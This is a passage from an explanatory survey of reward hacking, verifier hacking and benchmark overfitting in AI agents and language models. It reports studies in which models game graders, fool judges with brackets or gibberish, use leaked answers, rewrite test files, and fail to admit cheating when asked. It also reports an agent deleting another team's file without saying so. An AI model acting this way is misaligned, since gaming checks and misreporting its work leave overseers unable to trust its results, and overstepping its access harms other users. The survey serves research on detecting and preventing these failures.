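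The grader runs outside the agent's workspace and recomputes the correct answers. A separate set of rules flags exploits in each run's log. A run can therefore be both correct and exploitative, as when o3 searched the log. The rates below measure task gaming, including attempts that earned no undeserved credit.

Thaman tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The harder versions of the tasks have more data, tighter limits and added decoys, but leave the available exploits unchanged. This selection covers the range:

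| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose for all 13 models on the harder versions. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. Thaman concludes that agents turn to exploits when honest work becomes long compared with the shortcut. The results from chains only partly fit this explanation. Exploits became much more common at a chain length of five, the first length to include a step whose result the agent can't check for itself. Thaman attributes the jump to that loss of feedback.

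The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and their initial training. Afterwards, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from example responses, while R1-Zero learned only by reinforcement learning. The difference between 0.6% and 13.9% is suggestive, but the models' later training differed entirely, and Thaman treats the result as an association.

The benchmark's initial setup was meant to copy common practice, with grading scripts and metadata stored where the agent could read them. Thaman then restricted file access, protected the scoring files, checked each step and made the grader stricter. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. So the agents could do most of the tasks without exploits and had been taking shortcuts they didn't need.

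The largest differences are well outside the margin of error, but the smallest rates are less reliable. Ten attempts at a six-step family give 60 scored steps, so a single exploit would be 1.7%. Thaman lists rates as low as 0.3% for one family, which can't be simple proportions of that sample. The detection rules are also imperfect. Thaman found three false alarms in 50 flagged runs and no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs, but the true miss rate could still be several per cent, as large as many of the rates in the table.

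Searching the models' written reasoning would also have missed some exploits. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale, usually an appeal to efficiency or lack of time, and the other 28% came with none.

### Rules, judges and a better judge that failed

A mathematics checker can use either handwritten rules or a language model to decide whether two answers are equivalent. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared the two methods on answers to problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, and two people who reviewed 200 of them agreed closely with it.

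Three widely used rule-based checkers had *precision* (the share of accepted answers that are correct) above 99%, so they produced almost no false positives. But *recall* (the share of correct answers that the checker accepts) fell to 78% on one of the harder collections. Rules have trouble matching equivalent answers in unfamiliar forms, such as "180 minutes" where the answer key has "3 hours". The checkers also rejected more of the stronger models' correct answers, partly because those models solved problems whose answers are complicated to write down.

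Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid checker, in which a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked whatever the rules rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the hybrid reached an average of 58.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.1% when trained with the rules alone.

The next step was to improve the judge by fine-tuning it on verification. On the answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But about 450 steps into a new training run, the reward from this judge rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same model's answers did not. The model had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the judge was marking these answers as correct. Accuracy on the benchmarks fell and the run collapsed. With the original,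 less accurate judge, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment.

This is an unusually pure case of verifier hacking, because the criterion, a match with the known answer, was sound and a bracket fails it. Raychev and colleagues found a similar mismatch between a judge's accuracy and its usefulness in training. A fixed set of test answers contains mistakes that models already make, but training pushes a model toward mistakes that the judge will accept, which the set may not include.

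Huang and colleagues then tested the judges directly by attaching 13 kinds of bogus answer to about 470 problems. Opening with a claim that the answer was correct fooled the original judge 21.7% of the time and the fine-tuned one 35.0% of the time. But the fine-tuned judge accepted gibberish less often than the original, 10.6% against 20.8%, although gibberish was one of the two tricks that broke it in training. Results on a list of known attacks therefore don't reliably predict which weakness a model will exploit during training. Two judges from another project, which give verdicts without written reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of the bogus answers in each main category. They may be harder to fool, but that evidence also comes from a fixed list of attacks.

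Meta's *Gaia2* had the same problem with a more elaborate checker. Its agents work in a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. For each task, people listed the smallest set of actions that changes the phone's contents in the required way. The checker tries to match the agent's actions to that list. It requires exact agreement on details such as which email the agent answered, and uses a language model to judge whether free text means the same as the reference. It also checks the order and timing of actions.

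In search tasks, most of this machinery goes unused. The checker ignores what the agent reads and evaluates only its final message to the user, so the verdict depends heavily on the language model that judges that message. When the researchers used the checker as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill its final message with increasingly complicated code, and the judging model accepted such messages. In the printed example, the agent says it will name the person with whom the user has the most appointments, then gives a tangle of template commands instead of a name.

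The researchers gave the judge another question, the same for every task, about the style of the message rather than its content. They report that this stopped the exploit in later experiments. On 450 hand-labelled runs, the full checker had a precision of 99%, compared with 53% for a language model judging alone. This is good evidence for combining exact rules with a judge. It is weaker evidence of how the checker would perform against an agent trained to beat it, because the labelled runs were a fixed set, like the one on which Huang's fine-tuned judge had looked better.

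### Cheating in evaluation logs

Models also exploit checkers after training has finished. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman summarise CAISI's search of its own past evaluations, which it published in late 2025. They define evaluation cheating as exploiting a difference between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement".

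The definition depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. CAISI's parent agency, the standards body NIST, explains in its *Background* to the findings that a result can mislead even if the model breaks no stated rule and doesn't understand that its solution is off limits. Evaluators can therefore apply the definition without guessing at the model's motives, but they need to know what they meant to measure, which may not be clear from the task's written instructions.

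CAISI divides cheating into two categories. *Solution contamination* occurs when an agent gets information that reveals the answer and that it wouldn't have in the realistic setting. This can happen even to a model trained before the benchmark existed, because the leak occurs during the test. *Grader gaming* occurs when an agent crafts a solution that scores well without doing the intended task. This category covers both verifier hacking and reward hacking in the narrow sense. In CAISI's example, the evaluator wants a bug fixed, but the grader checks only whether the unit tests pass. As with the date function that stores its answers, which label applies depends on whether the criterion is fixing the bug or passing the tests.

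CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three language models reviewed logs because there were too many for people to read. Each model received the log, the original score, information about the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude. It rated its confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10 and cited the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful cheat.

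| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Logs with a success due to cheating, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the reviewers could have missed cases. Pooling the models also hides how unevenly they cheated. All five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, which gamed the grader on 1% of its 498 tasks. On CVE-Bench, the loopholes were concentrated in particular tasks, and several models found the same loopholes. Each task required the agent to use a specific flaw to produce some effect, such as making a server stop responding, but the grader checked only for the effect. Some agents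 flooded the server with data until it stopped responding, without using the flaw.

CAISI searched the Cybench logs of 14 models for attempts to guess a secret answer from clues in the prompt. All 14 tried at least once, and none guessed correctly. A low rate of successful cheating may therefore be due more to a checker that is hard to exploit than to a model that rarely tries to cheat.

Later audits of security tasks found much more cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined attempts by 22 models at 23 tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating when the prompt didn't forbid it. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all logs, not just passes, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Removing the cheated passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%, so about 15% of all attempts were cheated passes, which is still about fifty times CAISI's figure. Newer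 models, different tasks and a closer audit could all contribute to the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five models it tested on cyber tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of them did not admit it when asked.

People and judging models can both miss exploits in a log, so another approach is to plant exploits that leave an unmistakable trace. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this in a benchmark of command-line tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The program reliably detects the planted exploits, but a reviewer would still have to catch an agent that exploits some other fault in the checker.

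### Rates in December 2026

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, has more recent figures. Its "Reward Hacking" score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

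In further results listed in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. Four models with downloadable weights had rates between 16.6% and 44.1%, Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar rates is uncertain, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is clear.

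According to Faisal, the score covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan counts that as cheating whether or not the agent deceived a checker.

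## When does training amplify a checker's mistakes?

Training against a faulty checker doesn't always produce a model that exploits the faults. In some experiments, the trained models are about as capable as models trained against much stricter checkers. In others, an exploit spreads to nearly every response. Researchers have drawn two explanations from these results, one that a model inherits its exploits from the base model and the other that training amplifies exploits that were rare at the start.

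### Evidence for inheritance

A checker can make many near-random errors without doing much harm to training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems from the MBPP collection. For each problem, the training program sampled a group of responses and compared their scores. The researchers reversed all the test results in each group with a fixed probability. At reversal rates of up to 20%, the final score stayed within one point of the score from clean training, although the confidence interval at 20% included a loss of nearly three points.

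Reversing every result in a group reverses the update that the group produces. If this happens 20% of the time, the average update still points in the right direction, at 60% of its normal strength. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly predicts that random errors in general should change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as the checker accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of its rewards were wrong, although the theory predicted only slower learning.

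Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the model had no consistent error to exploit. But a test suite that misses a bug misses it every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied these persistent errors by training two sets of models on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One set earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests per task instead.

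The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward, but the models trained on them were hardly worse. On held-out tasks scored with the extra tests, they trailed by 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow during training in any of three model families. Zhang then looked at 11 recurring wrong outputs that the original tests accepted. Nine were at least as common among the base models' wrongly accepted programs as among the trained models'. Training on the weak tests had failed to correct mistakes that the models already made.

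Zhang planned the comparison of final performance in advance, but the analysis of where the mistakes came from was exploratory. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps. In the family Zhang examined most closely, about half of the supposedly wrong programs were actually wrong, and many of the rest failed because the extra tests were faulty.

### Evidence for amplification

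In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that required combining numbers to reach a target. The models wrote their solutions in one file and could also rewrite the file that tested those solutions. When the researchers trained eight models on the test results, only two learned to cheat.

The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated but got through the researchers' filter, which, like those developers commonly use, kept every solution that passed its tests. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B had the same preparation and almost never cheated, so a few bad examples did not always lead to widespread cheating. In some runs, models stopped producing correct solutions they had found earlier.

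Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted faults in an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker. One version accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word but still reasoned mostly correctly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the sound checker, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. Another version accepted any response containing "python". The model began writing fake code with invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

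Whether training amplified the checker's mistakes depended on how often the base model used the triggering phrase and on whether responses with that phrase were better or worse than average. The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to the outcome. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it produced a worse model.

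In these experiments the researchers supplied either the bad examples or the fault. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used a more ordinary weakness, a checker that tests only whether an answer gives the right outputs. Each task describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound, and the model must find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applies the proposed rule to the listed trains and compares the labels, so it also accepts an answer that lists the eastbound trains by name. Giving such a list is verifier hacking, because the task explicitly requires a rule about the trains' features.

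Helff and colleagues built a second checker that renames the trains and cars but leaves their features unchanged, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of the old names fails. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. When the original checker supplied it, both checkers' scores rose together until about step 250. The original checker's score then kept climbing while the second checker's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the second checker supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

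This is direct evidence that the choice of checker caused the shortcuts, but it comes from one kind of puzzle and one size of model. The paper's survey of finished models is suggestive but not conclusive. GPT-5 nano used shortcuts on 368 of 1,000 tasks, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 used none, but outsiders can only presume how OpenAI trained each one. Among the open models, Olmo 3 32B used no shortcuts and Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, used 13.

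### The inheritance result

The inheritance account has a mathematical basis. Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning for moving away from the base model. For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of response $y$, $\pi(y)$ the trained model's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training then aims to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

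The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Gao and colleagues used to measure distance, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a new set of probabilities,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes them add up to 1. Substituting this definition turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

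The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The remaining sum is another divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating the base model's probabilities, with the reward as the evidence.

Training thus multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Two responses with the same reward get the same multiplier, so if a checker gives 1 to both a correct answer and an exploit, optimal training leaves the ratio of their probabilities as it was in the base model.

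Suppose that on one prompt, 40% of the base model's answers are correct, 5% are wrong but pass the checker, and the checker rejects the other 55%.

| Penalty | Correct | Accepted but wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.0% | 5.0% | 55.0% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 61.3% | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 88.2% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| $\beta$ approaching 0 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0% |

The correct answer is eight times as likely as the exploit in every row, but the exploit's share of all responses rises from 5% to 11.1%. A study can therefore find inheritance if it measures exploits as a share of accepted responses, but amplification if it measures them as a share of all responses.

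Averaging over prompts can mislead too. If we add a harder prompt on which the base model is correct 1% of the time and exploits the checker 9% of the time, exploits make up 25% of accepted responses across both prompts before training and 51% after full optimisation. The share rises because the harder prompt contributes far more accepted responses than before, even though the odds haven't changed on either prompt.

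Exploits inherited from the base model can still become common. If the base model never solves a prompt but exploits the checker once in a thousand attempts, full optimisation makes every response to that prompt an exploit. But if a pass-or-fail checker accepts every correct answer, the formula implies that the probability of a correct answer can't fall on any prompt, because no response earns more than a correct one. The collapse in the "python" experiment and the lost solutions in *Countdown-Code* therefore need another explanation.

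### What sharing one network changes

Real training takes many small steps and may use little or no penalty. Even on a single prompt, those steps can change the relative odds of equally rewarded responses. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) notes that ordinary gradient training favours whichever of these responses is already more probable. In the worked example, the correct answer would gain and the exploit would end below 11.1%. If the exploit had started out more likely than the correct answer, the exploit would gain instead.

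A larger departure comes from using one network for every prompt. An update that makes a certain wrong answer more likely on one prompt usually makes it more likely on others. Training also judges each response against the average. If a model passes a fraction $V$ of the time, an accepted response scores $1-V$ above average and a rejected one scores $V$ below. Suppose a fraction $u$ of prompts accept the same wrong answer, and the model is equally likely to give that answer on all of them. The net push on the answer is then roughly proportional to

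$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V.$$

If 60% of prompts accept a wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely while the model's pass rate is 45%, and less likely once the pass rate exceeds 60%. If a single prompt accepts it, training makes it less likely almost from the start, because nearly every other prompt rejects it.

Li and colleagues tested this with a very small model of about 100,000 parameters. It answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems with two-digit strings, so they could compute the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong string. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64, while keeping the checker's error rate the same.

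The researchers measured the *hack fraction*, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over problems. It was 0.128 in the base model. After training, it was 0.025 when each problem had its own wrong string and 0.160 when all 64 shared one. Accuracy was 97.4% with separate strings and 84.0% with a shared string. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the hack fraction no longer depended on how many problems shared the error. This is strong evidence that sharing caused the difference.

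The evidence that training raised hacking above its starting level is weaker at that step size. The ten runs with a universal error ended with hacking levels between 0.02 and 0.56, and the median of 0.11 was below the base model's 0.128. With steps three times as large, all ten runs amplified the universal error, by 0.60 on average, and still suppressed the isolated ones. With even larger steps, training amplified the isolated errors too. Training favored widely shared errors over isolated ones at every step size where it converged, but whether either kind grew or shrank depended on the step size.

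Whether training amplifies an error depends on how many prompts the checker accepts it on and whether the model tends to make it on those prompts. When Li and colleagues built base models that gave a shared wrong answer about equally often on every problem, training suppressed that answer even when the checker accepted it on half the problems. In the main experiment, the base model had learned each wrong answer mainly on the problems where the checker accepted it, so the other problems did less to suppress it. The formula $u - V$ also ignores other effects of sharing that were about as large, and it is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

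Li and colleagues tested two repairs on a checker that had one universal error and a different isolated error for each problem. One repair removed the universal error and the other removed all the isolated ones, so both eliminated the same number of wrongly accepted answers. At the step size a developer would have chosen based on the reward, removing the universal error led to 98.7% accuracy and removing the isolated ones led to 90.9%. With steps three times as large, the gap was 38 points, with a confidence interval from 22 to 55. The checker's own score was at least 0.973 in all these conditions, so a developer could not have used it to tell which repair had worked.

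A penalty for moving away from the base model has a drawback as a defence. It pulls training back towards the inheritance result, which also undoes any suppression of isolated errors. In the condition where every problem had its own wrong string, a strong penalty returned the hack fraction to its starting level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

These findings may explain why earlier studies disagree. The wrong programs in Zhang's tests were specific to each task, whereas rewriting the test file in *Countdown-Code* works on every puzzle. Li and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured how widely the errors in those studies are shared across tasks. It also doesn't fit perfectly, because Zhang found that task-specific errors persisted rather than that training suppressed them.

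An error that a checker accepts on many tasks probably acts like a general exploit, which a model can learn once and use on tasks it has never seen. Learning an error that the checker accepts on only one task is more like memorisation, since the model has to connect one wrong answer with one task and gains nothing elsewhere. Fresh tasks under the same checker would therefore expose the isolated error, because the score would drop, but not the general exploit, which would still earn credit.

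Answers can share the same error even when their words differ. In the train puzzles, each list of names is different, but listing names works on every task. Li and colleagues' experiment covers only identical strings, so whether its result extends to a shared method of cheating has not been tested.

### Measuring the damage exactly

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute how good a model's answers are during training, which most studies can only estimate. The model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, citing some of ten features, such as the tool requested or the user's login level. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features decided each case. The true score rewards citing the features that mattered and leaving out the rest.

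The 4-billion-parameter model began with a true score of 0.731. Training with the exact score as the reward raised it to 0.871. The researchers then trained the same model against seven kinds of degraded checker while recording the true score of every response. The results fell into four patterns:

- **Padding.** One checker asked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to cite more of them, in one case eight where three had decided the matter. This checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.
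- **No signal.** A checker that looked only at whether the explanation named the right decision gave almost every response full marks. With nothing to compare, 137 of 150 training steps taught the model nothing, and the true score drifted to 0.714.
- **Dilution.** Random mistakes about which features the model had cited reduced the true score gradually, to 0.821 at a 5% error rate and 0.641 at 30%.
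- **Little harm.** A checker using an outdated policy and one using a language model to read the explanations both gave results close to exact training. They misjudged the level of many scores but usually ranked explanations in the right order.

The inheritance result applies only to responses with equal rewards, so it doesn't rule out padding. A short explanation may miss a feature that matters, so a padded one is more likely to earn full credit, and even ideal training would favour it.

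Padding is verifier hacking if the criterion requires an accurate explanation, and reward hacking in the narrow sense if it requires only that the cited features suffice. The criterion was more clearly flawed in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, where Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained models on whether their responses met constraints such as a required format. Across five model configurations, average constraint scores rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale.

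Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict the pattern before training. They gave each checker pairs of prepared explanations and measured how often it rated the worse one higher, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. The checker that rewarded padding rated the worse explanation higher 21% of the time, and its scores were too high on average. Among checkers that misranked pairs equally often, those that scored too high did more damage than those that scored too low.

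The prediction is more reliable about the kind of damage than about its size. In ten further runs on a second implementation, the padding checker always lowered the true score relative to exact training, and the drop was clear in seven. But the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. The researchers tested several possible causes of the difference but couldn't explain it.

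### What a checker's own scores cannot reveal

An exact score is rarely available, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* asks what developers can learn without one. The paper first works out when exploits increase as a share of accepted responses. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which changing the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct responses, exploits and rejected responses. Let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are exploits. Under idealised training in very small steps, $q$ grows when

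$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term can be positive or negative, depending on whether the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct ones. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so exploits that are already common add to their own growth. In a small simulation, correctness improved along with the reward when exploits began as 10% of accepted responses. When they began as 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and when they began as 50%, it declined throughout.

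A developer can't calculate this condition from the checker's verdicts, since it depends on which accepted responses are wrong. The paper proves that no amount of extra logging helps. The same checker can return the same verdicts in two situations, even if every accepted response is correct in one and some are exploits in the other. Training then proceeds identically in both and leaves identical records, so no method that uses only those records can tell the situations apart, or guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct responses. A person who reads the responses may still recognise a fake solution by using knowledge the checker didn't have.

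The paper's remedy uses *audits*, which show whether particular accepted responses are correct. The training program adjusts each update to make the exploits that audits find less likely, but removes any part of the adjustment that would slow the rise in the acceptance rate. If the acceptance rate keeps rising while exploits decline, correct responses must be becoming more common.

To test the method, the researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker read only the last two digits of each response, and each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Training with audits of every accepted response raised the share of correct responses to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter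 of them raised it to 95.2%.

The test conditions suited partial auditing. The model began with many examples of the exploit, and copying the hint worked on every prompt, so each audit that caught it gave evidence about all the other prompts. The paper's guarantee requires the audited exploits to cover all those the model produces, though according to the paper, partial coverage can work when correcting the audited ones also reduces the rest. Errors specific to single tasks would probably need many more audits. Renaming the trains, as Helff and colleagues did, gives the same kind of information with less effort, but it works only when a developer knows of a change to the task that should leave a correct answer correct.

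## How does repeated use of a benchmark produce overfitting?

A benchmark score can be misleading even when the checker has no faults and the criterion captures the whole goal. The repair of the date function correctly passed, but the agent had recalled it, so the pass was a poor predictor of how the agent would handle other repairs.

Let $p(m)$ be the share of all tasks of some kind that a system $m$ would solve, and let $\hat p(m)$ be the share it solves of $n$ test tasks chosen at random from them. If the developer settled on $m$ without any information from those $n$ tasks, $\hat p(m)$ may be too high or too low, but it is right on average. Once the test tasks have influenced $m$, $\hat p(m)$ tends to be too high. They can influence the model's weights, a person's choice between models, or the decisions of an AI agent that runs experiments by itself.

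### Four routes to an inflated score

A model can memorise test tasks along with their answers. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused this by training small language models on the public test questions of HELM-lite. The benchmark has ten sets of tasks in areas such as medicine, law and mathematics. After training on nine of the sets, a model with 69 million parameters beat the best score on the public leaderboard in all nine. On the general-knowledge set, it scored 88.5%, compared with 80.9% for the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored zero on the tenth set, which the researchers had left out of training.

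Measuring benchmark overfitting strictly requires new questions of the same kind as the old ones. The tenth set contained a different kind, so the collapse doesn't strictly measure it, but it does show that a leading score can require little general ability. Answers can also leak during the test, as CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified.

A second possibility is that a developer tries many versions and reports the best, which is probably also one of the luckiest.

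Developers can also adjust a system in response to its scores. In a competition to detect the Higgs boson in physics data, described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), one team tuned its parameters semi-automatically to raise its score on the public leaderboard. It came first there but eighth in the final ranking, which used data the organisers had withheld. Programs that automatically improve the set-up around an AI agent can overfit in the same way. In tests reported in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), one such program, GEPA, made strong gains on its first set of tasks, but those gains carried over poorly to new tasks.

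A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble the test without using any test item. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* cites IFBench, a benchmark whose makers found that models trained to obey a small set of checkable constraints did poorly on constraints they hadn't seen. Whether this is benchmark overfitting depends on what counts as the same kind of task. If the model does just as well on new prompts with familiar constraints, its score on the original test was accurate for that narrow kind of task. But if the original test was supposed to measure instruction-following in general, its short list of constraints was also a proxy objective, and the case is close to reward hacking in the narrow sense.

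### The luck of selection

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and 100 equally good systems each have a 50% chance of solving any task. If all the results are independent, the standard deviation of one system's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.0224,$$

or 2.24 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The best observed score should therefore be about 55.6%, which is 5.6 points too high. On 500 fresh tasks, the winner should fall back to 50%.

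The excess grows slowly with the number of systems and shrinks as the test gets longer:

| Equally good systems | Expected excess, 500 tasks | Expected excess, 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |

Real systems' scores are rarely independent, since versions of one model tend to solve and fail the same tasks. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.75, the excess for 100 systems and 500 tasks would halve to 2.8 points. Systems also differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead usually reflects greater ability.

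In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this *winner's curse* in prompt tuning. They used two automatic search methods to find better prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. They scored each shortlist of prompts on separate questions and compared the top score with a reference value. The top score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, depending on the subject and the search method. The two values gave the same result in only 109 of 176 cases when used to judge whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

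Only part of that excess is luck, because a prompt that is truly better than the others will also beat the reference. The reference is the expected score of a rule that picks prompts from the shortlist at random, with nearly equal chances at the setting used. A cleaner comparison from the same results uses a method that picks the best prompt on half the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages over ten splits. The naive top score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than that average. Even this gap may slightly overstate the luck, because choosing with half the questions leads to somewhat worse choices.

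In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) found a similarly modest effect from tuning hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) on the test set. For eight model designs on each of five tasks, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, picked one by its score on a separate validation set and one by its score on the test set, and repeated the process 30 times, training 36,000 models in all. Picking on the test set raised the reported test score by an average of about 0.1 to 2.8 points, depending on the design and task. In 35 of the 40 cases, this was less than the ordinary variation between runs.

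When every design was tuned on the test set, the ranking barely changed. It was identical on three tasks, and on each of the other two, one pair of nearly equal designs swapped places. Test-set tuning can thus leave a ranking usable while making every score in it too high. But when Fregonara and colleagues tuned only one design on the test set and its rivals properly, that design overtook at least one rival in 18 of the 40 cases. They searched at random, without using earlier scores, so a developer who follows up on promising results could overfit more.

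### Why responding to scores can be worse

The 100 systems in the calculation existed before anyone saw a score. If a developer instead designs each new system in response to earlier scores, those scores can gradually reveal the test answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits this.

Suppose the 500 tasks are yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. An attacker submits 100 lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes the majority answer to each question. The kept lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and combining them adds up these small advantages. The majority answers should score about 60%, compared with 55.6% for the luckiest single list, even though the attacker would still average only 50% on new questions. With 500 random lists, the majority answers should score about 71% and the luckiest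 list only about 57%.

In general, the score of the luckiest of $k$ submissions is too high by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$, while the excess from this attack can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Doubling the number of submissions adds little to the excess from luck but multiplies the excess from the attack by about 1.4. The theory of adaptive reuse is pessimistic because its results must hold even for developers who behave like this attacker.

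The *Ladder* limits the information a leaderboard gives out. It publishes a new, rounded score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of two points, the published best can rise at most 50 times, no matter how many submissions people make. Attackers learn nothing about most of their random lists, so they have little to combine.

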